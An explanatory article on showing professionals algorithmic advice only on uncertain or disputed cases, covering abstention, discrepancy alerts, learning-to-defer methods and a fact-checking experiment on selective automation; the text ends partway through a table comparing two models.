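# Algorithmic Advice Shown Only on Uncertain or Disputed Cases

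## What selective advice is and why designers use it

Selective advice means showing a professional a model's output on some cases but not others. The model is usually a program that has learned from past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as the probability that a scan shows cancer. The more familiar arrangement, always-on advice, shows the output on every case. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) notes that theories of advice-taking mostly address how much weight people give a recommendation that is always there. With selective advice, the professional also has to interpret the absence of a recommendation. Most of the research comes from medicine, with some from fact-checking, personal finance and other judgment tasks.

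### One scan under four designs

Suppose a patient's chest scan shows a faint spot on one lung, and a model estimates the probability of cancer at 58%, only slightly above even.

Under always-on advice, a radiologist sees the model's estimate, such as "cancer: 58%", for every scan. The estimate may appear as soon as the radiologist opens the scan, and the radiologist then weighs it against the image and decides. Some systems withhold the estimate until the radiologist has entered a provisional reading.

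Under abstention, the model withholds its prediction when it is unsure. The model still runs first, but 58% is below the confidence its designers require, so the number stays hidden. The radiologist sees either a blank space or a notice that the model has abstained, then decides without help. The notice in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) read "the model defers to you".

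With a discrepancy prompt, the radiologist first reads the scan and writes a report without seeing the model's assessment. The software then compares the two. If they conflict, it shows an alert to prompt a second look, and the radiologist can change the report or leave it. If they agree, no alert appears. Some breast screening tools work this way, showing an alert only after a reader has called a mammogram normal.

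The fourth design assigns the case to either the model or the radiologist. At 58%, the scan would normally go to the radiologist, who reads it with no model output on the screen. If the model had been confident that the lungs were clear, it could have issued the result itself, without a radiologist opening the scan. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the example of a screening system that clears normal results and passes only abnormal cases to the radiologist.

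| Design | Who judges first | On screen when the model is unsure | On screen when the model is confident | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on advice | Model | The prediction | The prediction | Radiologist |
| Abstention | Model | A blank or an abstention notice | The prediction | Radiologist |
| Discrepancy prompt | Radiologist | Usually nothing | An alert if the report conflicts, otherwise nothing | Radiologist |
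| Allocation | Model, to sort the case | The scan alone | Nothing, since the radiologist never gets the case | Whoever receives the case |

Allocation comes in two main forms. In selective automation, the model decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Learning to defer trains a model together with a rule that sends each case either to the model or to a human expert. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes this choice as mutually exclusive. The rule can depend on more than the model's confidence, because learning to defer usually includes an explicit model of how well the human performs (*The Confidence Gate Theorem*, 2026). Such a rule might leave the 58% scan to the model if radiologists did even worse on faint spots.

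The last column of the table is also less definite than it looks. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system at a Shanghai hospital that works much like a discrepancy prompt but uses written rules instead of a learned model. The system checked each prescription after the physician had entered it, and flagged 4.84% of about 2.6 million in 2024. Physicians could ignore a reminder. A warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory alert blocked the prescription until they revised it. The hospital stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions with reminders, 54.2% of those with warnings and 96.91% of those with mandatory alerts. The levels probably covered different kinds of fault, so the force of the alert doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, when physicians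 cannot dismiss a prompt, the software makes a good part of the decision.

### When the model is unsure

Designers use a predicted probability like 58% for two opposite purposes. One is to withhold the prediction, because a shaky guess could mislead the radiologist. The other is to draw attention to the case, for example by marking the scan as uncertain, moving it up the worklist or asking for a second reader. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that predicted probabilities can serve this second purpose by showing when a recommendation needs more scrutiny. The phrase "the system acts on uncertain cases" could therefore mean that the radiologist sees either less information than usual or more.

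A blank screen means different things in different systems. In a system that abstains, it means the model had no answer reliable enough to show. In a system that prompts only on discrepancies, it means the software checked the report and found no conflict worth raising. A radiologist who moved from the second system to the first and kept reading blanks the old way would mistake a warning for reassurance. Here, "silence" refers only to the second kind of blank, where no prompt appears on a case the professional knows the system has checked.

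The professional's own uncertainty can also trigger the advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Pranav Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, that uses both the clinician's confidence and the model's to decide when to show the model's output. But no rule based on the model's confidence can catch every error, because a model can be confident and wrong. If it gave a scar a 97% chance of being cancer, an abstention rule would still show that estimate.

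### Wrong advice and too much advice

Selective designs address two complaints about always-on advice. The first is that wrong advice makes good judges less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. The size of that drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers. But the experiment does show that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced readers. If a model makes most of its mistakes where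 it is unsure, hiding those predictions should prevent much of the harm.

The other complaint is that people stop reading advice that comes too often. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year each. For every additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The records can't prove that volume was the cause, but acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, which suggests that volume and repetition are more likely causes than clinicians simply getting bored of an alert.

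These complaints call for withholding different kinds of advice. To protect people from wrong advice, a designer removes the predictions most likely to be mistaken. Protecting their attention means removing advice that adds nothing, much of which will be correct, such as a message telling a radiologist that the scan shows the tumor she has just reported. Abstention is better suited to the first aim, and discrepancy prompts to the second. Wolczynski and colleagues expect abstention to help with both, since it filters out poor advice and leaves fewer recommendations to weigh. How much it helps depends on how many predictions the rule removes.

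### How often a prompt or a silence is right

Judging any of these designs requires a few statistical terms, which the Epic Sepsis Model can illustrate. Hundreds of US hospitals used this model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a later check on 38,455 hospitalizations, the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it left unflagged, was 83%.

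A nurse can't work out how far to trust an alert from these two figures alone, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition. The published results imply a prevalence of about 6.6%. In 1,000 hospitalizations, then, about 66 involve sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them and misses 44. It also flags 17% of the other 934, or about 159, which brings the total to 181 alerts, of which 12% are right. The remaining 819 patients get no alert, which is correct for about 775 of them, or 95%.

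So the model's silence looks trustworthy on this ward because sepsis is rare there, even though the model misses two of every three patients who have it. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where 30% of patients had sepsis, 45% of alerts would be right, but only 74% of silences would be. Dividing scans between a model and a radiologist can also change prevalence, because once the model has cleared the obviously normal scans, disease is more common among those the radiologist sees.

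Designs that depend on confidence also need a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 scans to which it assigns 90% confidence, it should be right on about 90. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a calibrated decision model, sets out the usual rule, which accepts the model's answer only when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. If 600 of 1,000 scans reach a 90% threshold and the model is wrong on 30 of them, the rule has a coverage of 60% and an error rate of 5% on the cases it covers. Designers can raise the threshold to try to reduce errors, but this usually lowers coverage. If the model is poorly calibrated, it might be right only 70% of the time when it assigns 90% confidence, so the designer can't tell from the threshold how accurate the accepted answers will be.

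### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

Compliance is acting on a prompt, and reliance is treating the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. A person's rates of compliance and reliance can differ. A clinician who acts on 15 of 20 prompts has a compliance rate of 75%. If another 200 cases show no prompt and she makes no further check on 190 of them, her reliance rate is 95%.

The distinction comes from research on alarms. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reported an experiment in which students kept responding to warnings even when the warnings were not valid. The results hinted that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. In 2004, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* developed this idea into a framework. In principle, compliance (the response to an alert) and reliance (the response to silence) should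 be independent, with compliance depending on how often alerts are right and reliance on how often silence is right.

Experiments support only half of this. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students searched blurred images for a target digit, with a red cue for "threat" and a green one for "no threat". Compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But reliance on green cues depended on the accuracy of the red ones. When only 75% of red cues were right, students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were right. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found a similar pattern with an aid that monitored a gauge while students did a tracking task. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while missed problems appeared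 to reduce only reliance. False alarms therefore make people less willing to trust a system when it is silent. However, the green cue in the 2012 study was a visible all-clear, which may not affect people the same way as a blank screen.

Compliance and reliance are not mistakes in themselves, but people make errors when they give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. Following wrong advice is a commission error. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an omission error, which some writers on radiology call automation complacency. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes an omission error in which a novice puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything".

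In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students doing a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92, although they had been told that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84, so an aid can improve overall performance while causing errors that people would rarely make alone.

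Selective advice changes the opportunities for both kinds of error. Abstention hides some wrong predictions, so professionals have fewer to follow. With discrepancy prompts, most cases get no prompt, and in any of those the professional may miss what the software missed. Whether people make more or fewer errors depends on their behavior, which can't be inferred from a model's accuracy. One open question is vigilance, meaning how carefully professionals examine a case when no prompt appears. Another is whether they will still overrule a prompt when prompts are rare and each one implies that they have made a mistake. A third is ownership, meaning which decisions they regard as their own when software has checked, withheld or taken over part of the work.

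## How a model learns which cases to leave to a professional

The simplest rule is the confidence threshold, which depends only on the model's confidence in its most likely answer. At a threshold of 80%, the scan with a 58% probability of cancer goes to the radiologist. So does a scan with a 30% probability, because the model's confidence that there is no cancer is only 70%.

The threshold comes from assigning a penalty to abstaining. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and passing the case on has a penalty of c, a model with confidence p has an expected penalty of 1 − p when it answers. It should therefore answer only when 1 − p is less than c, which means p is above 1 − c. Setting c to 0.2 gives the 80% threshold. Researchers have studied versions of this rule since at least 1970, but it assigns the same penalty to abstaining in every case, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent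 Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

The threshold rule ignores how likely the professional is to get a case wrong. That chance accounts for most of the risk in passing a case on, and it varies from case to case. A radiologist might be nearly perfect on a type of fracture that confuses the model, but worse than the model on faint spots. If the model is unsure about both, the rule sends both to the radiologist. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning to defer, similarly objects that ordinary abstention optimizes the model in isolation, although patients receive a mixture of the model's answers and the professional's.

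### Counting the expert's mistakes too

Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty for passing a case to the expert with the expert's record on past cases. Each training example includes the case, the true answer and the expert's answer. For chest scans, these might be the image, a biopsy result and the radiologist's reading. The true answer has to come from a source other than that reading, or the expert would appear never to make a mistake.

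The computer then fits two functions. The classifier, h, gives an answer to each case x. The deferral rule, r, gives 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the case goes to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag define the loss as the average, over all cases, of

(1 − r) × (model wrong) + r × (expert wrong)

where "model wrong" is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the true one and 0 otherwise, and "expert wrong" works the same way. The model's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, and the expert's only on the cases the model defers. A designer who wants to save the expert's time can add a charge to the second term.

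Comparing the two terms case by case gives the best possible rule. If the model keeps a case, the expected loss is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest answer. If it defers, the expected loss is 1 minus the probability that the expert is right on a case like this one. So the system should defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model (a tie can go either way). If there is a charge for the expert's time, the expert's probability of being right must be higher by at least that much. The rule applies regardless of why the expert is better. For example, a radiologist may have a better record on certain kinds of scan because they have the patient's history, which the model lacks.

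An example shows how much this rule can differ from a threshold. Suppose there are three equally common types of case and the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence on each type matches its accuracy.

| Case type | Model's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | 80% threshold | Comparative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90% | Model: 95% | Model: 95% |
| Second | 70% | 85% | Expert: 85% | Expert: 85% |
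| Third | 60% | 55% | Expert: 55% | Model: 60% |
| Average | 75% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 80% |

The threshold rule beats both the model and the expert working alone, but it loses five points on the third type by deferring cases that the expert handles even worse than the model. Changing the threshold doesn't help. The model is less confident on the third type than on the second, so any threshold that defers the second also defers the third. A threshold of 65% would defer only the third type and score 73.3%, which is worse than never deferring. The comparative rule also sends the expert fewer cases, one in three instead of two in three.

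One drawback is that no person ever looks at the third type of case, even though the model is wrong on 40% of them. Leaving these cases to the model is still the more accurate choice, since the expert would be wrong on 45%. But a hospital might want a further test for these patients, or a person who is accountable for the decision, and the loss has no term for either.

### A loss that a computer can minimize

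Computers train neural networks by making many small adjustments to their parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss is hard to minimize this way because it changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong or a case moves from the model to the expert, so nearly every small adjustment leaves it unchanged. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize. Researchers call a surrogate consistent if minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the original loss. Before 2020, consistent surrogates existed for problems with two possible answers, but attempts to extend them to more answers had failed.

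Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A network that chooses among ten diagnoses gets an eleventh output, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the eleven scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss on each training case is

− log(share of the true answer) − (expert right) × log(share of "defer")

where "expert right" is 1 or 0. When the expert was wrong, the second term disappears, and training simply raises the share of the true answer. When the expert was right, training raises the shares of both the true answer and "defer", which compete because the total is fixed.

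Over many similar cases, the shares settle in proportion to how often training raises each one. Suppose the second case type has only two possible answers. The model's preferred answer is correct 70% of the time, the other answer 30%, and the expert is right 85% of the time. These add up to 185, so the shares settle at 70/185, 30/185 and 85/185, or about 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the case goes to the expert. On the third type, the same calculation gives about 39% for the model's answer and 35% for "defer", so the case stays with the model. Mozannar and Sontag proved that when the surrogate reaches its minimum, the largest share always belongs to the option that the optimal rule would pick. To use this method, an existing network needs only the extra output and the new loss.

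The proof assumes that the network can represent any function, and it concerns the average over the whole population of cases, not a finite sample. Under these conditions, a more obvious method also finds the optimal rule. A designer can train the classifier in the ordinary way, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defer whenever the second model is more confident in the expert than the classifier is in its own answer. This method can fail when the classifier is too simple to do well everywhere, because training it alone uses some of its limited capacity on cases the expert would have taken. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, which no straight line can sort. A line fitted to all the cases probably sorts neither group well, while joint training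 can defer the larger group and fit the line to the smaller one.

The loss from training in two stages depends on the classifier. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, proved that in the worst case, two-stage training adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate, where d measures how flexible the classifier is. This minimum is ten percentage points when d is 9 and a tenth of a point when d is 999.

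Two-stage training also makes better use of scarce data. A hospital may have many scans with a confirmed diagnosis but few that one particular radiologist has read. The two-stage method can train its classifier on all the diagnosed scans, whereas the joint method, in its basic form, can use only those the radiologist has read. A new hospital would have no record of its own radiologists' strengths, so Charusaie and colleagues also designed a procedure that chooses which cases to ask the expert about, to find where the expert goes wrong with as few requests as possible.

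### When the expert's accuracy changes

All of this assumes that the expert's chance of being right is a fixed property of the case, as recent theory still often does. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behavior among the things its analysis leaves out.

One reason to doubt the assumption is that deferral itself can change how well people do. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that deferral rules skew the mix of cases. They trained models on chest X-rays of which about 3% belonged to the rarer class. Rules that deferred about 10% of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then had 226 online participants each sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw an even split, and two others each saw 90% of one kind. People who saw the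 even split classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw mostly smooth galaxies, although the images came from the same pool.

This result is odd because research on visual search would predict more mistakes on the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a reasonable mix of answers and start to doubt themselves when the same one keeps coming up. In the lopsided groups, the longer someone had been giving one answer, the more likely a switch was to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were laypeople who received no feedback and no warning about the mix. A radiologist who knew what the system tends to defer might cope better. Still, if a drop of that size took the expert in the three-type example from 85% to 75% on the second type, the comparative rule would score 76.7% instead of 80% and would no longer beat the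 expert working alone.

Experts' performance also changes over the course of a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their method accounts for this change when it compares the expert with the model, so the same scan might go to the radiologist at nine o'clock and stay with the model at noon. One version trains a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and whose inputs include whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome.

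Mou and colleagues tested both versions mainly on simulated experts. On everyday photographs, the simulated expert's accuracy followed the curve of a real annotator, and taking time into account raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the annotator. They also replayed the real answers that three annotators had given to 200 images each. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over ordinary learning to defer, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The replay is the more convincing test because real answers also reflect which images a person finds hard. The chest X-ray test is weaker evidence because they exaggerated a fatigue pattern from a published study of radiology residents so that differences between the methods would show.

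Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points on the photographs. The method therefore works best when the expert's decline is similar from one session to the next. Feedback helps more when the expert departs from the pattern, but it arrives only for deferred cases, so a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert can't detect when the expert has recovered.

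In that method, the expert tires as time passes, regardless of who handles each case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that only deferred cases tire the expert. It models the expert's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, peaking, and then falling along an S-shaped curve as deferred cases accumulate. It also assumes that every deferred case is equally tiring and that the expert recovers only between sessions. After the peak, each deferral lowers the expert's accuracy on later cases, so it may be worth having the model handle a moderately hard case to keep the expert fresh for a harder one. Comparing two probabilities one case at a time can't account for this, so Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that is rewarded for correct answers over a whole session while keeping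 the number of deferrals within set limits.

The policy helped more when the simulated experts tired quickly. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, its accuracy with these experts, averaged over every possible division of the work, was 72.4%, against 67.4% for the best competitor. When the experts stayed alert, it was 79.6% against 78.8%. No live users took part. One test used a published fatigue curve, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but Zhang and colleagues applied it to a simulated reader of colon tissue images. Their simulated experts were also equally likely to err on easy and hard images, so the experiments show the value of tracking fatigue but provide little evidence about experts who are better at some cases than others.

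Both methods train before deployment. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the rule keeps learning while it is in use, with experts who come and go and whose skills shift. After each case the system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was correct, so when it defers, it gets none on whether its own answer would have been right. Under fairly strong mathematical assumptions, Dang and colleagues proved that the total shortfall against the best fixed deferral strategy grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. The average shortfall per case therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly. Its bound falls to a tenth when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

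The main test used 100,000 news articles and three simulated experts, each of whom knew two of four topics and guessed on the rest. To discover changes, the algorithm sometimes chose at random among all its options. It did this half the time at first, and still one time in ten after 10,000 articles. Because some of the options were answers, the algorithm occasionally gave a random answer. That does no harm with news topics, but a hospital couldn't issue random diagnoses to find out whether its radiologists had improved.

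Experts can also be too busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a large language model that passes questions to experts who have limited capacity and give feedback late. The downside of deferring a question depends on the state of the system at the time, so a question worth deferring when the experts are free might not be worth deferring when they have a backlog.

### Extra advice on deferred cases

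In the basic design, the expert sees a deferred case with no help from the model. But the model's assessment may still be useful to the expert, even when the model isn't reliable enough to decide the case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) gives the deferral rule a third option. The rule can let the model decide, send the case to a radiologist alone, or send it to a radiologist with the model's assessment.

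The test used stored readings of 324 chest X-rays, which radiologists had assessed for various findings both with and without AI assistance. The model alone was right on 92.0% of judgments, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance on 92.3%. A rule that chose among all three options reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases. Ordinary learning to defer, which has two options, reached 92.0%, the same as the model alone.

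The size of that gain calls for some caution. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into a single artificial expert, and the result doesn't describe any actual radiologist. The best score also needed only the name of the finding, such as fracture or fluid around the lungs. A rule with only that information can learn which reader does best on each finding, but it can't distinguish hard images from easy ones. This is useful but much cruder than the case-by-case comparison in the theory. Rules trained with a formal surrogate like the one Mozannar and Sontag introduced did worse than simpler ones, reaching 94.4% at best. This doesn't contradict the consistency proofs, which guarantee nothing for small datasets.

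The ranking was similar on two larger X-ray collections, except that ordinary learning to defer now beat every individual reader. For these collections, however, Sun and colleagues had to simulate both the model's answers and the assisted readings by flipping correct answers at a set rate for each finding. Ordinary learning to defer had failed on the recorded answers, so its success here is a reason to be wary of the many results that rely on simulation.

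With several experts and several kinds of advice, the system has to choose both an expert and the advice to give them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system makes both choices before seeing what the advice contains, and that each expert and each source of advice carries a known fee. For each expert, the best policy finds the advice option, including no advice, with the lowest total of expected errors and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total. This can be an expert who does poorly alone, if the right information helps them enough.

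Training such a system brings back the problem of consistency. Suppose the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. But a natural surrogate, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can rank each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs. The first expert then scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the surrogate picks the second. It counts the expensive advice against the first expert even though the system would never buy that advice. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating the expected error of every pair of expert and advice and adding the fees afterwards. On a fact-checking task, this lowered the combined cost of errors and fees from 0.584 to 0.576 at one level of fees. The experts were language models and other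 classifiers running on labeled datasets, so the experiment didn't test how people would use the advice.

Information can also flow from the expert to the model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes Learning to Ask, in which the expert's input goes into a second, enriched model that makes the prediction, instead of replacing the model's answer. The experiments used synthetic and real expert data. The method suits an expert who knows something useful about a case without knowing the answer, but it takes the final decision away from the expert.

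People may respond differently to a deferred case depending on whether they see the model's prediction, its confidence or only a notice that it has abstained. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, therefore make the display one of the system's choices. For each case, the system decides whether to defer, what to show, and how to combine the person's answer with its own prediction. It learns what tends to follow each combination of choices from records of past interactions. If the cost of the expert's time later changes, for instance on a night shift, the system can work out a new policy from what it has already learned, without retraining or returning to the records.

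Gao and colleagues tested this approach with a simulator fitted to real interactions, with recorded work by radiologists using AI, and on house-price predictions. The approach matched or outperformed the methods they compared it with. It needs records that cover the displays it might choose, so a hospital that has only shown its radiologists a percentage has no data on how they would respond to a warning. It also assumes that people will keep responding to each display as they did in the records, which would not hold for a radiologist who has since learned to distrust the model.

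## Letting the model decide confident cases and people decide the rest

Selective automation can work with much less information about the professional than the methods above need. In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) reduce everything a designer needs to know about people to a single curve. They estimated the curve from one experiment, used it to predict how five designs would perform, and then tested all five to check the predictions.

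### The curve and the rule

The method applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Here x is the model's calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and V(x) is the probability that a person gets the case right after seeing x. If nobody looks at the case, the system gives the more likely answer, which is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should therefore automate a case when V(x) is below that probability, and otherwise hand it to a person.

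Suppose the model puts the probability of cancer at 4%. On its own, the system would report no cancer and be right 96% of the time. If radiologists who see "4%" are right on only 93% of such scans, perhaps because they sometimes find a shadow suspicious anyway, the model should decide. For a scan at 58%, the system would report cancer and be right 58% of the time. If radiologists who see that number are right on 70% of such scans, they should decide.

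This resembles the comparison in learning to defer, except that V measures people's accuracy when they can see the model's probability. V therefore reflects the effect of seeing it, and the designer doesn't need to know whether people follow the probability, ignore it or stop looking closely at the case.

A person who saw x and weighed it correctly alongside their own evidence would never be less accurate than the model, because they could always copy the model's likelier answer. Automation can therefore improve accuracy only by avoiding the mistakes people make in using advice, though it might save time even if people made no such mistakes.

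The shape of V also determines what to show people. If the curve is convex, meaning it lies below the straight line between any two of its points, the designer should always show the exact probability. Merging equal numbers of cases at 20% and 80% into one group labeled "50%" would give an accuracy of V(0.5), which is lower than the average of V(0.2) and V(0.8). If precise advice made people stop making an effort, the curve could have a hump, and merging some cases would then be worthwhile.

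The main assumption behind all this is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability x, not on how the message is worded or how the number was produced. So people must do equally well on cases the model rates at exactly 70% and on an even mix of 50% and 90% cases labeled "70%". The assumption can still hold if people work less hard when the model is confident, or give its probability the wrong weight, as long as their response depends only on x.

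Letting the model decide confident cases and people decide the rest usually fails when the person and the model have overlapping evidence. In the extreme case, they have exactly the same evidence, so the person can only guess on cases the model rates at 50%, and gets half of them right. A group in which half the cases are at 0% and half at 100% also averages 50%, but the person would get all of those right because the evidence in each case is decisive.

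### Five designs for checking facts

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 41,969 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables. About 65% were true. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against the known answers. Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and broadly matched US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. Each screen showed a statement, the model's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own probability. Setting the slider above 50% counted as answering "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with the accuracy of their probabilities. They learned the right answer after every statement.

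In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each and always saw the model's probability. They were right on 73.5% of them, and the model alone would have scored 73.3%. People did better than the model when its probability was 50%, getting about 62% right. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the model. The estimated curve of people's accuracy against the model's probability was close to convex, so the best design was to automate statements below 33% or above 69% and show people the probability for the rest.

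In September, 2,000 new participants each checked 40 statements, eight under each of five designs, in random order. The predictions in this table come from the first stage.

| Design | What participants saw | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, probability shown | Statements between 33% and 69%, each with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, probability hidden | Statements between about 40% and 67%, all labeled with their average, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
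| No automation, three-level signal | Every statement, labeled 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, probability shown | Every statement, each with its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No automation, probability hidden | Every statement, with only the overall share of true ones | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. The best design scored 1.6 points higher than the model alone and 2.6 points higher than showing people every statement with its probability. Both differences were statistically significant.

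In the two automated designs, participants never saw the automated statements, so the researchers used the model's expected accuracy for them in both the predictions and the results. Predictions and results could therefore differ only on the statements that people checked, which makes their close match less impressive.

Without automation, the prediction errors mattered more because they went in opposite directions. People who saw every probability did worse than predicted and people who saw none did better, so the benefit of showing the probabilities was 3.5 points instead of the 6.2 predicted from the first stage. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the main assumption was slightly violated, because statements on which the model was confident also seem to have been easier for people. People checking those statements without help would then do better than the curve implies.

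### Why the model's view added so little

After the model had decided the confident cases, showing people its probability on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This is because the curve is fairly flat in the middle, where people were right about 62% of the time when they saw 50% and about 64% when they saw 57%. Neither probability gave them much information. Only the confident probabilities could have changed their answers, and the model had already decided those cases.

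A more complex way of combining the two judgments wouldn't have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical rule using both the participant's answer and the model's probability for every statement could reach 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% from automating the confident cases and leaving the rest to people.

People's slider answers suggest that they under-used confident advice because they had too much faith in their own research, rather than because they distrusted the model. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers used answers given without the model's probability to estimate how informative people's own research was. They then compared how people combined that research with the model's probability to the correct way of doing so. Fixing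 overconfidence alone would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while fixing neglect of the model alone would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, so these figures are less certain than the accuracy results.

A designer might try to overcome under-use of the model's advice by exaggerating its confidence, for example by reporting any probability of 75% or more as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the numbers at face value. Once people had learned what the numbers really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than if the designer had reported the actual probabilities.

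Advice also slightly reduced effort. In the second stage, showing the probability on every statement cut the average time per statement from 48.3 seconds to 44.6, and the share of statements on which people reported using an outside source from 69% to 63%. The drop was largest where the model was confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. The quality of their own research barely changed overall, but it fell by an estimated 2.7 points on statements the model rated below 25%.

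Effort may respond more sharply in other jobs. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40% and lowered overall accuracy. Under the same assumption, the curve would then have a hump, and a vaguer display would work better than an exact one.

Automation saved far more time than advice did. Average human time per statement, including statements nobody checked, fell to about 20 seconds with the probability shown and 16 with it hidden. Hiding the probability therefore looks better on this task, since it takes a fifth less human time for almost the same accuracy.

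### With a stronger model

A designer who already has the curve can estimate the effect of a better model without recruiting anyone. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using a random sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, web search |
|---|---|---|
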